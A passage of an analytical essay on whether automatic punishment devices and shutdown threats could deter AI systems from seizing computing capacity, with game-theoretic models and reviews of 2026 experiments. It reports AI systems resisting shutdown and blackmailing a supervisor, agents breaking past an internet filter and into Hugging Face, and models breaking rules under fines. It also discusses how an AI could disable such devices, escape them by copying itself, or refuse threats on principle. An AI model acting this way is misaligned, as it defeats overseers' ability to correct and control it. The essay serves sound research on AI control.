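He also describes a side effect relevant to any commitment device. Under the old policy, Anthropic's risk assessments would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were adequate, because any other finding would have had dire consequences for the company. He expects honest assessments to be easier without those consequences. An organisation that had to suspend its own AI system under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act would also be tempted to play down the system's risks.

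Karnofsky does credit the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he thinks the company would not otherwise have done to the same degree. He concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The American budget cuts suggest something similar, since Congress tolerated the small ones and cancelled or replaced the large ones.

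#### The critics

Several commenters on Karnofsky's post saw the change as a broken promise. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major revisions and had discussed escape clauses in his earlier writing on such policies. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely also believe that Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, say the old policy contained a commitment to pause.

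The objection about changing the commitment seems right, whatever the company intended in 2023. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. No outsider has to agree. By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, provided there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's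 own judgment of its rivals.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company lower the safety requirements it committed to if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may change.

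### Stopping by choice

Less than six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies stopped some of their work anyway. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

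OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

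These decisions show that AI companies will sometimes pause to their own detriment, even in a competitive market, but not that anything bound them to do so. The companies chose to pause after seeing what had gone wrong, and they also decided when to resume. OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pauses were also meant to restore control over the systems, so they were incapacitation and repair, not punishment.

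If companies stopped every time a system broke its limits, AI systems could still learn from that record, and might believe a future shutdown would happen even without a commitment device. But pausing training for a few weeks is much less disruptive than stopping a country's freight and payments, so the companies' behaviour in 2026 is weak evidence about what people would do when the disruption would be that great.

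## What must be true for a binding threat to deter an AI system?

A commitment device settles only whether humans would carry out a threat. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay about states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, lists seven conditions for deterrence, one of which is the will to act. The threatener must also draw a line that the forbidden act has to cross, monitor it, explain it clearly, and have the means to punish. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the target must respond to costs and benefits.

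Even a well-built device deters an AI system only if the system knows about it, believes that it works, minds the penalty, and gives in to threats as a matter of policy. Suppose building and maintaining the device lowers humans' payoff by 1 point, whatever the AI does. In the retaliation game, humans would get 9 if the device deterred a seizure and 0 if it had to punish one, compared with 4 without a device. The device would be worth having only if it deterred the AI more than 4/9 of the time, about 44%. If each of the four conditions held with 80% probability, independently of the others, the threat would work only 41% of the time. At 85% each, it would work 52% of the time.

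### Knowing about the device

Models of commitment usually assume that the second player sees exactly what the first has done. Bagwell (1995) dropped this assumption in *Commitment and observability in games* and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first player's advantage. In the retaliation game, the first move is the humans' choice of whether to install the device.

| | The AI complies | The AI seizes |
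|---|---|---|
| Device installed | AI 2, humans 9 | AI -5, humans 0 |
| No device | AI 2, humans 10 | AI 6, humans 4 |

If the AI sees this choice perfectly, humans install the device, the AI complies, and humans get 9. Suppose instead that the AI's information is wrong 1% of the time. If the AI is already certain that humans have installed the device, it will treat any sign of a missing device as an error and comply. But humans who expect this do better by not installing the device, which gets them 10. If the AI is already certain that there is no device, it will treat any sign of one as an error and seize the capacity, so humans have no reason to install one. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, humans don't install the device and the AI seizes the capacity.

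This argument depends on the device having drawbacks, since otherwise humans would have no reason to leave it out. Any real device would cost money and could raise false alarms. A government might therefore be tempted to announce a device but secretly leave it disconnected, and an AI system could infer this.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the game above, with 1% noise, humans would install the device about 98% of the time. The AI would comply whenever it saw a device, and also about 83% of the time when it saw none, in case it had missed one. Humans would average 8.98, almost the full 9, and would still average 8.8 with 10% noise.

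Both equilibria are possible, and theorists disagree about which one players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the one that preserves the first-mover advantage. Schlag and Oechssler (2001) examined a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* and found that almost all of them can lead to the equilibrium in which that advantage is lost.

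*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the question on students playing a similar game for money. With 1% noise, the number of first movers who chose the move that exploits commitment rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14 of 20. In a separate ten-round session with 10% noise, it rose from 3 to 9 of 11. Second movers who received the signal for that move acted against it in only 16 of 212 cases.

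The students mostly believed the signal, and first movers learned to rely on this. An AI system might also consider whether humans had an incentive to cheat, so the experiment is only modest evidence of how it would behave. Still, Bagwell's result seems more useful as a warning about announcing costly devices than as proof that they cannot deter.

One way to reduce the problem is to let the AI system spend effort on inspecting the punishment device. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies contests in which the second mover can spend resources to get a more precise signal of the first mover's action, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

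### Believing that it works

An AI system might know that humans claim to have a commitment device but not believe them. An announcement alone is weak evidence that the device exists, because humans choose much of the information the system receives and benefit if it believes them, whether or not the claim is true.

Leskelä defines commitment ability as being able to give others a correct model of what one will do. This is hard when minds are opaque to each other, and harder when one is much more capable than the other. A machine has an advantage because an AI system could inspect the machine's design more easily than a cabinet's intentions. But Leskelä warns that a party can open itself to inspection after secretly changing something in its surroundings. With chip licences, for example, officials could keep a spare signing key in a safe and use it to renew a licence after a seizure.

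A device's past performance could also make its threat believable. Models of guards and attackers commonly assume that the guards can commit to a pattern of patrols, because an attacker can learn it by watching them repeatedly. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, points out that if the attacker could not observe the guards, it would arguably be more natural to model the two sides as choosing simultaneously. A device that has never fired has no record for an AI system to learn from. A device that took away a tenth of a system's computing power for each small violation would build a record, but small penalties would be weak evidence that it could impose a large one.

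Convincing an AI system that a threat is binding may conflict with other security measures. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* criticises developers for training AI on the practices they use to detect malicious behaviour, which it compares to giving an adversary one's war plans, and recommends more secrecy. To combine secrecy with deterrence, humans would have to disclose the trigger and the penalty while hiding the details that would help a system evade them, but those details may be the most convincing evidence that the threat is binding.

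### Minding the penalty

An AI system that is certain the device will punish it may still have no reason to care. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) compares AI agents with the people who run scientific computers. A scientist deciding whether to loosen a check to make a failed simulation look successful knows that doing so could damage their career, and this affects the decision. Engineers can retrain an AI agent, restrict its tools or terminate it after the same act, but it has no career or professional standing to protect.

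To be deterred, an AI system must both predict a penalty and give that prediction weight when it chooses what to do. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that foresees that loosening a check will hide an error, and does it anyway because its developers rewarded it for finishing the task. An agent could likewise predict its own shutdown accurately and give the prediction no weight. DeBardeleben argues that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. A call to a language model often keeps no memory of earlier calls, and where an agent seems to persist, the continuity usually comes from the software around the model.

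Developers could try to give AI systems the missing preference. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might come to care about continued operation or reputation, and that penalties might then influence them. But a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects, which would replace a problem of delegation with one of evasion. Punishment would help only if humans could impose it reliably without giving the system new reasons to escape their control, which DeBardeleben calls a demanding condition.

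The usual reply is that a system with long-term goals would count shutdown as a loss even if it had no special concern for itself or feelings about being shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead" and explains that a system can't achieve most goals once it has shut down, so staying on is useful for a wide range of goals.

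The reply is persuasive for some systems, but it does not show that many systems have such goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the informal and formal arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown both need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Showing that a threat of shutdown deters them would require much the same assumptions. A system may also have a goal that others can complete. If it wants a bridge built and expects its replacement to build the bridge, it loses little by being shut down.

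DeBardeleben's own account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of the reply. The OpenAI agent was looking for solutions to a test and kept pursuing that assigned objective after its containment failed. If it had no other goal, a threat to shut it down a week later probably would not have deterred it. A threat to void the test result might have, but that would be deterrence by denial rather than by punishment.

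*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* questions whether an uncontrolled AI could be deterred, partly because sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once the system can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

The paper's broader doubt that a self-preserving AI would respond to penalties at all seems weak, because such a system by definition has something a threat could endanger. Its argument about copying and resources is better, because a system can care a great deal about survival and still ignore a threat that cannot reach it. If so, a commitment device has to be in place, and the system has to believe in it, before the system escapes, while it still depends on humans for computing power.

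DeBardeleben and the defenders of the reply may both be right, because they have different systems in mind. A system that handles short, separate tasks has little to lose from a later penalty, while one with distant goals has more to lose but also more reason to disable the device. Deterrence would therefore work best on systems with distant goals, which many safety researchers hope nobody will build. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that a superintelligence can be aligned with human interests only if it has no preference for preserving itself. If developers built such a system, a threat to shut it down would not deter it.

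### When there are many copies

Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the designers of a commitment device must decide which copies to punish. The copy that seized the computing capacity may have stopped running before a licence expires. Punishing the copies that are still running would deter that copy only if it cared about them or about a goal it shared with them.

Suppose the copies do share a goal, and each contributes equally to it. If the device stops a fraction *f* of the copies, the AI's payoff from seizing falls from 6 to 6 − 11*f*, or to −5 if the device stops every copy. To deter the AI, a device that is certain to fire must then stop more than 36% of the copies, and one that fires 60% of the time must stop more than 61%.

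This assumes that losing half the copies does half the damage. If a single surviving copy could restore the others and finish the job, the device would have to stop all of them. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of stopping each copy, independent of the others. With 1,000 copies, it would stop them all about 36.8% of the time, just above the 36.4% needed to deter. With 1,100 copies, that would fall to 33%, and the threat would fail.

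Punishing every copy of a system for what one copy did also weakens the promise that compliance will be safe, because a copy that complies can lose everything over a seizure by another copy. Copies that work for different users with different instructions may behave differently, and a criminal might control some of them. Punishing only the responsible copy avoids this problem, but the penalty may be trivial for a system whose copies share a goal.

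### Systems that ignore threats on principle

Some AI systems might understand a threat, believe it and dislike the penalty, yet still refuse to give in. The reasoning is that others gain nothing by threatening an agent if they can predict that it will never give in. Supporters often express this in terms of logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent should choose a general policy for making decisions, taking into account how others respond when they predict that policy.

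Suppose an AI in the retaliation game is known to seize the capacity whether or not humans install the device. Humans would then get 0 if they installed it and 4 if they did not. If they realised this in time, they would not install it, and the AI would get 6 instead of the 2 it gets by complying. If they installed it anyway, the AI would get −5. Refusing on principle therefore gives the AI a higher expected payoff than complying if the chance that humans will back down is above 7/11, about 64%.

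The essay *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a less extreme policy, which it explains with a game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. If $5 would be fair, a player offered $4 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, then gets slightly less than $5 on average and has no reason to make an unfair offer. *Probabilistic Negotiation* stresses that the aim is not to retaliate harder against worse offers.

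An AI system could treat a punishment device in the same way. If it complied slightly less than 4/9 of the time, the device would fire more than half the time, and humans would get slightly less than 4 on average, which is no better than they would do without the device. If the AI never gave in, the device would fire every time. In either case, humans would pay for the device and suffer the punishments without gaining anything from deterrence.

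#### Extortion and fair enforcement

Defenders of this policy still recommend responding to some unwelcome consequences. In the discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, they agree that a borrower should pay the mortgage to avoid losing the house. A lender repossesses a house to recover its money, and a landlord evicts a tenant to let the flat to someone who will pay. Such acts serve the enforcer's own interests even if they don't change anyone's behaviour, so they resemble what Schelling called warnings. The defenders regard a penalty as a threat if it exists only to influence the target. They accept imprisoning people to stop them from committing more crimes, but argue that punishment meant purely to deter would not work on smarter agents.

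This distinction still applies when the penalty is automatic. One participant objected that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder, which cannot be persuaded to stop. The essay's author replied that an agent of this kind would swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody had rolled to make it swerve. An automatic punishment device is like the second boulder. Such an agent would consider why humans had built the device, so removing their later choice would not sway it.

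Humans might answer that they are only enforcing fair terms, since they owned the computing capacity. The defenders allow for fairness, and the essay's author does not consider taxes clearly unfair even though governments back them with threats. But an AI system might have its own view of what is fair, and the theory does not specify whose view should count. One participant asked for a mathematical version of the theory that would imply the essay's conclusions, and another recalled hearing that finding one was still an open problem.

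Another objection is that both sides can reason the same way. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, pointed out that the reason for a target to ignore all threats is also a reason for a threatener to carry them out regardless of the response. If humans and the AI system each bound themselves before learning what the other had done, the AI would seize, the device would fire, and they would get 0 and −5. The commenter thought cooperation among targets might favour an outcome without threats, but that other factors could favour the threateners.

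A further objection is that governments have good reason to punish one offender to discourage others. This could make punishing an AI system worthwhile for humans even after a seizure, provided other AI systems were watching and would respond. But if those systems also ignored threats on principle, punishing the first would not discourage them.

It is unclear whether advanced AI systems would adopt a policy of not giving in to threats. The essay suggests that training will probably produce this policy in sufficiently capable systems, but offers no experimental evidence. Developers might also encourage it deliberately, because an AI system that gives in to threats would be an easy target for criminals. It might be hard to train a system to resist blackmailers but still give in to a government's punishment device, especially if the system had to judge for itself which threats were legitimate.

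Under the defenders' distinction, humans could still warn an AI system that they would cut off the capacity it had seized because they needed it back. A system that ignored extortion could take account of this warning. Humans would also have less need of a device to force them to carry it out, since they would already have a reason to do so.

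## How do present AI systems respond to threats of shutdown or punishment?

Present AI systems respond to threats, but larger or more likely penalties do not reliably make them behave better. Most of the evidence is indirect. A test of deterrence has to forbid something, attach a penalty to it, and let the system avoid the penalty by complying. Many experiments instead threaten to punish a system for performing badly, or tell it that it will be shut down whatever it does. Two experiments from the second half of 2026 come closer to a proper test, and their results are not encouraging.

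### Making a penalty more likely

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten language models act as investors in a simulated market for internet memes. In each round, a model chose a meme and a community to post it in, and popular posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or called for violence. The prompt included a warning that harmful posts could be removed and that the model would lose karma if they were.

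In one comparison, the researchers raised the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50%. In the retaliation game, this increase would push the probability of punishment past the 36% threshold, and the AI would start to comply. The models' share of harmful choices instead rose from 30.3% to 36.4% under neutral instructions, and from 40.4% to 42.6% when they were also under pressure to reach a target. Neither rise is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include a fall of at most about three points.

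The models may have misjudged what they stood to gain from harmful memes. An agent that knew the scoring would usually have avoided these memes once the chance of removal passed about 9%. Sakib and colleagues had not told the models how memes were scored, and they suggest that the models overestimate what provocative posts earn. If so, even a 50% risk may have looked worth taking. There was some sign that the threat deterred models under pressure. When the researchers cut the stated chance of removal to 20%, four of these models chose harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often, although the same models hardly changed without the pressure.

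Sakib and colleagues also report that agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one, which they interpret as a failure of punishment. But the figures pool all ten models, two of which chose harmful memes in about nine rounds out of ten. Such models face more removals and would probably have chosen another harmful meme anyway, so the pattern could appear even if no model reacted to punishment.

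The pressure in this experiment came mainly from a rule that eliminated any agent that missed its karma target. With all the pressure applied, harmful choices rose by an average of 14.8 points across the ten models. A smaller experiment with three of the models tested threatening language and the elimination rule separately. Threatening language alone had no clear effect, while the elimination rule raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8% even when worded calmly.

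This rule punished agents for missing a target, so it does not test whether punishing harm deters harm. It does show that a threat of elimination can push a system towards acts its designers want to prevent, if those acts seem to help it survive. It is also unclear whether the models were protecting themselves. When the same three models advised a client under the same pressure, they recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often than they had chosen them when investing on their own account.

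OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mentioned a harm or risk in its written reasoning every time it chose a harmful meme without pressure, but only 43% of the time when it chose one under pressure. A punishment device that relied on a model's stated reasoning to detect violations would therefore miss more of them when the model was under threat.

### When a small fine is worse than none

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied the size of a penalty and the chance of detection. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Some prompts mentioned no fine. Others mentioned a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, or larger fines, up to $7,200, with more likely audits. The researchers ran each request 25 times.

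The smallest fine only equalled the money saved by breaking the rule, and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule saved money on average. When the prompt commanded the models to follow the rule and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve complied every time. Adding the smallest fine lowered compliance in seven models and left the other five at 100%. When the prompt described the rule neutrally instead, the smallest fine lowered compliance in half of the models. Compliance fell further than it had under the command in four of the five models below.

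| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

With 25 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so chance could explain the smaller drops but is unlikely to explain the larger ones. Okamoto and colleagues compare the larger drops to a study of daycare centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which a fine for collecting children late made more parents late, apparently because they treated it as a price. Under the direct command, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance when the fine was large and an audit was likely.

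A weak commitment device could do similar damage. Suppose the AI in the retaliation game would comply 90% of the time because humans had told it to. Without a device, humans would get an average of 9.4. If announcing a device that punishes 30% of seizures led the AI to calculate whether seizing was in its interest, it would always seize, and the humans' average would fall to 3.1. A device that punished 40% of seizures would deter the AI, and humans would get the full 10. Humans who were unsure whether their device punished often enough to deter the AI might do better not to mention a penalty.

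Evidence of enforcement increased compliance much more than the small fine did. Adding to the prompt that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. This supports the idea that a device that has already carried out punishments would be more persuasive than one that humans have only announced.

The fine in this experiment fell on the company, so the results show how models respond to a threat to their employer. They may respond differently to a threat to themselves. Compliance with the rule also fell to 9% or less in every model when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, with neutral wording and the small fine.

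### Models that expect to be shut down

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews the best-known experiments on shutdown, which come from Anthropic and from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown.

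Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Neither experiment tests deterrence, because the model could keep running only by resisting. Under deterrence, a system stays on if it complies.

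The results still matter for deterrence if the models resisted because they gave weight to staying on. A threat of shutdown can deter only a system that gives weight to staying on, but such a system also has a motive to resist. In the retaliation game, the AI can avoid punishment by complying, or by disabling the device and then seizing the capacity. Even a device that otherwise never failed would stop deterring the AI if the AI had more than about a 64% chance of disabling it first. An experiment that let a model avoid shutdown by either complying or resisting would provide better evidence about deterrence than one that let it only resist.

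Researchers also dispute whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Schlatter and colleagues had told them to finish a task, and a shutdown would interrupt it, so the models may have given that instruction priority. Anthropic's scenario has a similar weakness. A story about an affair and an imminent shutdown strongly suggests blackmail, and a model might be acting out that role.

Schlatter and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions would stop AI systems from resisting shutdown. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced this to 2%. They concluded that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some leading systems and some situations.

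A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared once the prompt explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the prompt explained that the model was being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That reason should have alarmed a system that mainly wanted to survive, so confusion about the instructions seems the better explanation for these models, though Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain that way. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, all sides accept that the existing studies are very limited. The models in Palisade's main results date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

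The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) could measure sensitivity to shutdown more precisely. A model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a shutdown whose length the researchers set on a scale from 0 to 10. If a model switches to 2 once the shutdown is long enough, the switching point indicates how much weight it gives to the penalty. Unlike the shutdown studies, this game lets a model avoid the penalty without resisting anyone. But the researchers also instruct the model to maximise its points, so a model that always picks 3 might be following that instruction rather than showing indifference to shutdown.

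### Games in which players punish each other

In a public-goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing less. When human players can pay to punish each other, contributions usually rise.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public goods game with punishment using six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Spending one token on punishment took three from its target, enough to wipe out the gain from holding back five tokens. In human studies, the chance to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. With Qwen, it lowered them at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

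Misdirected punishment may explain this. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, which removed the reason to contribute. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at players who contributed less. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model would respond to a penalty that reliably followed the forbidden act, as an automatic penalty is supposed to.

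*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which seven agents chose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Agents running Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, about as much as people do, but they gave out roughly one punishment for every 17 rewards, whereas people gave out more punishments than rewards. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens and chose the group with punishments and rewards 28% of the time.

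These older models either cooperated with little need for punishment or mostly stayed where nobody could punish them. An AI system that could move its work to computers outside a commitment device's reach could avoid punishment in the same way.

Results from such games may not carry over from people to AI systems. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), twelve models played standard economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither does. People cooperate in 20% to 50% of cases, but each model cooperated either far more often or never.

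### Threats written into prompts

Whether a model gives in to a threat can depend on the wording of the prompt. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests a method of giving an AI system a decoy goal, so that anyone who threatens the system will target the decoy instead of something people care about. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, so the researchers wrote more elaborate prompts to make the models' behaviour more varied.

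Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. This is a problem for deterrence because if a model yields to anything phrased as a threat, its response doesn't depend on the penalty. Making the threat more credible or severe would then change little, and a criminal's bluff might work as well as a government's commitment device.

Other researchers have used threats to try to get better work out of models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages, including promises of money, threats of punishment and appeals to guilt, to a wide range of tasks. They tested five older models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Messages meant to motivate the models raised their self-reported motivation but did not consistently improve their work. Messages that called the task meaningless reliably made their work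 worse.

When the models could choose between two tasks, they were more likely to pick one that came with a threat of punishment. If the punishment was only for failing at that task, a system avoiding penalties had reason to pick the other one. Perhaps the models treated the threat as a sign that the task was important. This experiment concerns effort, not deterrence, but it gives reason not to assume that a model treats the word "punishment" as something to avoid.

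### Threats in simulated crises

Models have also faced deterrent threats while playing national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then privately chose an action that could differ from it. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

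Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflict escalated faster when each side found the other highly credible, whereas commitment devices rely on credibility to make the other side hold back. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

This tests deterrence between imaginary states, and the threatened losses fell on a country, not on the model. The design may also have discouraged concessions, because each game ended with a winner and a loser. In the retaliation game, by contrast, the AI still gets a payoff of 2 if it complies. Models might back down more readily if they kept something of value by doing so.

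One model, GPT-5.2, became much more aggressive when threatened with certain defeat. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used at least tactical ones in every game with a deadline. An AI system that expected to be shut down at a fixed time might likewise take risks it would otherwise avoid. This is a reason not to give a system long notice of a punishment it can no longer escape.

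### Automatic and discretionary threats

None of these experiments compares a threat that humans may choose to carry out with one that a device will carry out automatically. *MemeEconomy* comes closest, because a fixed elimination rule changed the models' behaviour and threatening language alone did not. But the rule punished models for missing a target, and the threatening prompts did not describe a person who might later relent. The rule may have changed the models' behaviour simply because it was specific enough to act on.

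Payne cites experiments, published in 2025 by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. The subjects were human, so it is not yet known whether language models would draw the same conclusion.

A model can infer that a discretionary threat is empty only if it reasons backward from the humans' last move. Teo's Qwen models apparently did not reason this way. They contributed as before even when the prompt announced the final round, in which holding back could have no later consequences. Making a punishment automatic adds nothing if a system never takes into account whether humans would carry it out. But Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models, playing a range of games, stopped cooperating in the last round. Such models might infer that a human threat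 was empty, so a commitment device would matter more for them.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether a commitment device makes a threat of punishment more effective. Researchers would give a model the same temptation, penalty and chance of detection in every run, and change only who or what decides on the punishment. In some runs, a person who loses by punishing would decide. In others, a program that nobody can stop would decide. If the model complied more often under the program, the device would have strengthened the threat.

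### When a model recognises the test

All these results depend on how the models interpreted their situation. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could distort the findings in either direction. A model might comply because it suspects researchers are checking its obedience, or ignore a threat because it thinks the scenario is fictional.

If a model carries on despite a 50% chance of a penalty, it may be indifferent to the penalty, or it may have concluded that the penalty isn't real. A better commitment device could help only in the second case.

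Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat, which they say suppresses behaviour that appears only in tests. This realism probably helps, but the suppliers, regulation and fines were still invented. More capable models may also become better at spotting such inventions, so a change between model generations could reflect better detection of tests rather than a change in how models respond to threats.

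Researchers could avoid part of the problem by actually imposing small penalties, such as cutting an agent's computing budget for the rest of a long task each time it broke a stated rule. The agent could then see from experience that the penalty followed.

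## How often would an automatic device fire by mistake?

An automatic device would probably punish far more harmless acts than forbidden ones, because almost everything it watched would be harmless. Suppose autonomous AI agents complete a million runs a day, and one run in ten million contains a real attempt to seize computing capacity. A monitor catches 99% of these attempts and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 harmless runs. It would then raise about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm about every ten days, so roughly 1% of the alarms would be real.

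Catching more attempts would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all of them, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in ten million, for half of the alarms to be real.

Designers could instead require two monitors to agree before the device fires. If the monitors erred independently, both would raise a false alarm on the same run only about once in 27 years, and together they would still catch 98% of attempts. But monitors that read the same records tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor also erred on one in a hundred of the harmless runs that set off the first, the two would raise a joint false alarm about every ten days, and only half of their joint alarms would be real.

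Nobody knows how often AI systems attempt such things, and the result depends heavily on it. One of the few published figures comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the monitor above would raise about 42 true alarms and ten false ones a day, so about 80% would be real. But Anthropic had told these models to break into computers and had unknowingly left them connected to the internet, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower. A device might therefore be fairly reliable if it monitored only a few dangerous tests, but very unreliable if it monitored every AI system in the country.

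### False alarms in the retaliation game

Let *f* be the probability that the device punishes the AI although it complied. Complying then gives the AI 2 if the device stays quiet and −5 if it fires, an average of

2(1 − *f*) − 5*f* = 2 − 7*f*.

Seizing is still worth 6 − 11*q*, so the AI complies only if 11*q* − 7*f* is above 4. Punishing the innocent weakens the reason to comply, so *q* has to be higher when *f* is higher. It has to exceed 36% without false alarms, 43% if *f* is 10%, and 68% if *f* is 50%.

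As false alarms become more frequent, the device leaves humans worse off than having no device well before it stops deterring the AI. Suppose the AI would seize the capacity with probability *p* if there were no device. Humans would then get 10 − 6*p* on average. A device that deterred the AI completely would give them 10 − 9*f*, which is better only if *f* is below 2*p*/3. This limit is lower for more trustworthy systems, and for one with a 1% chance of seizing the capacity, it is 0.67%.

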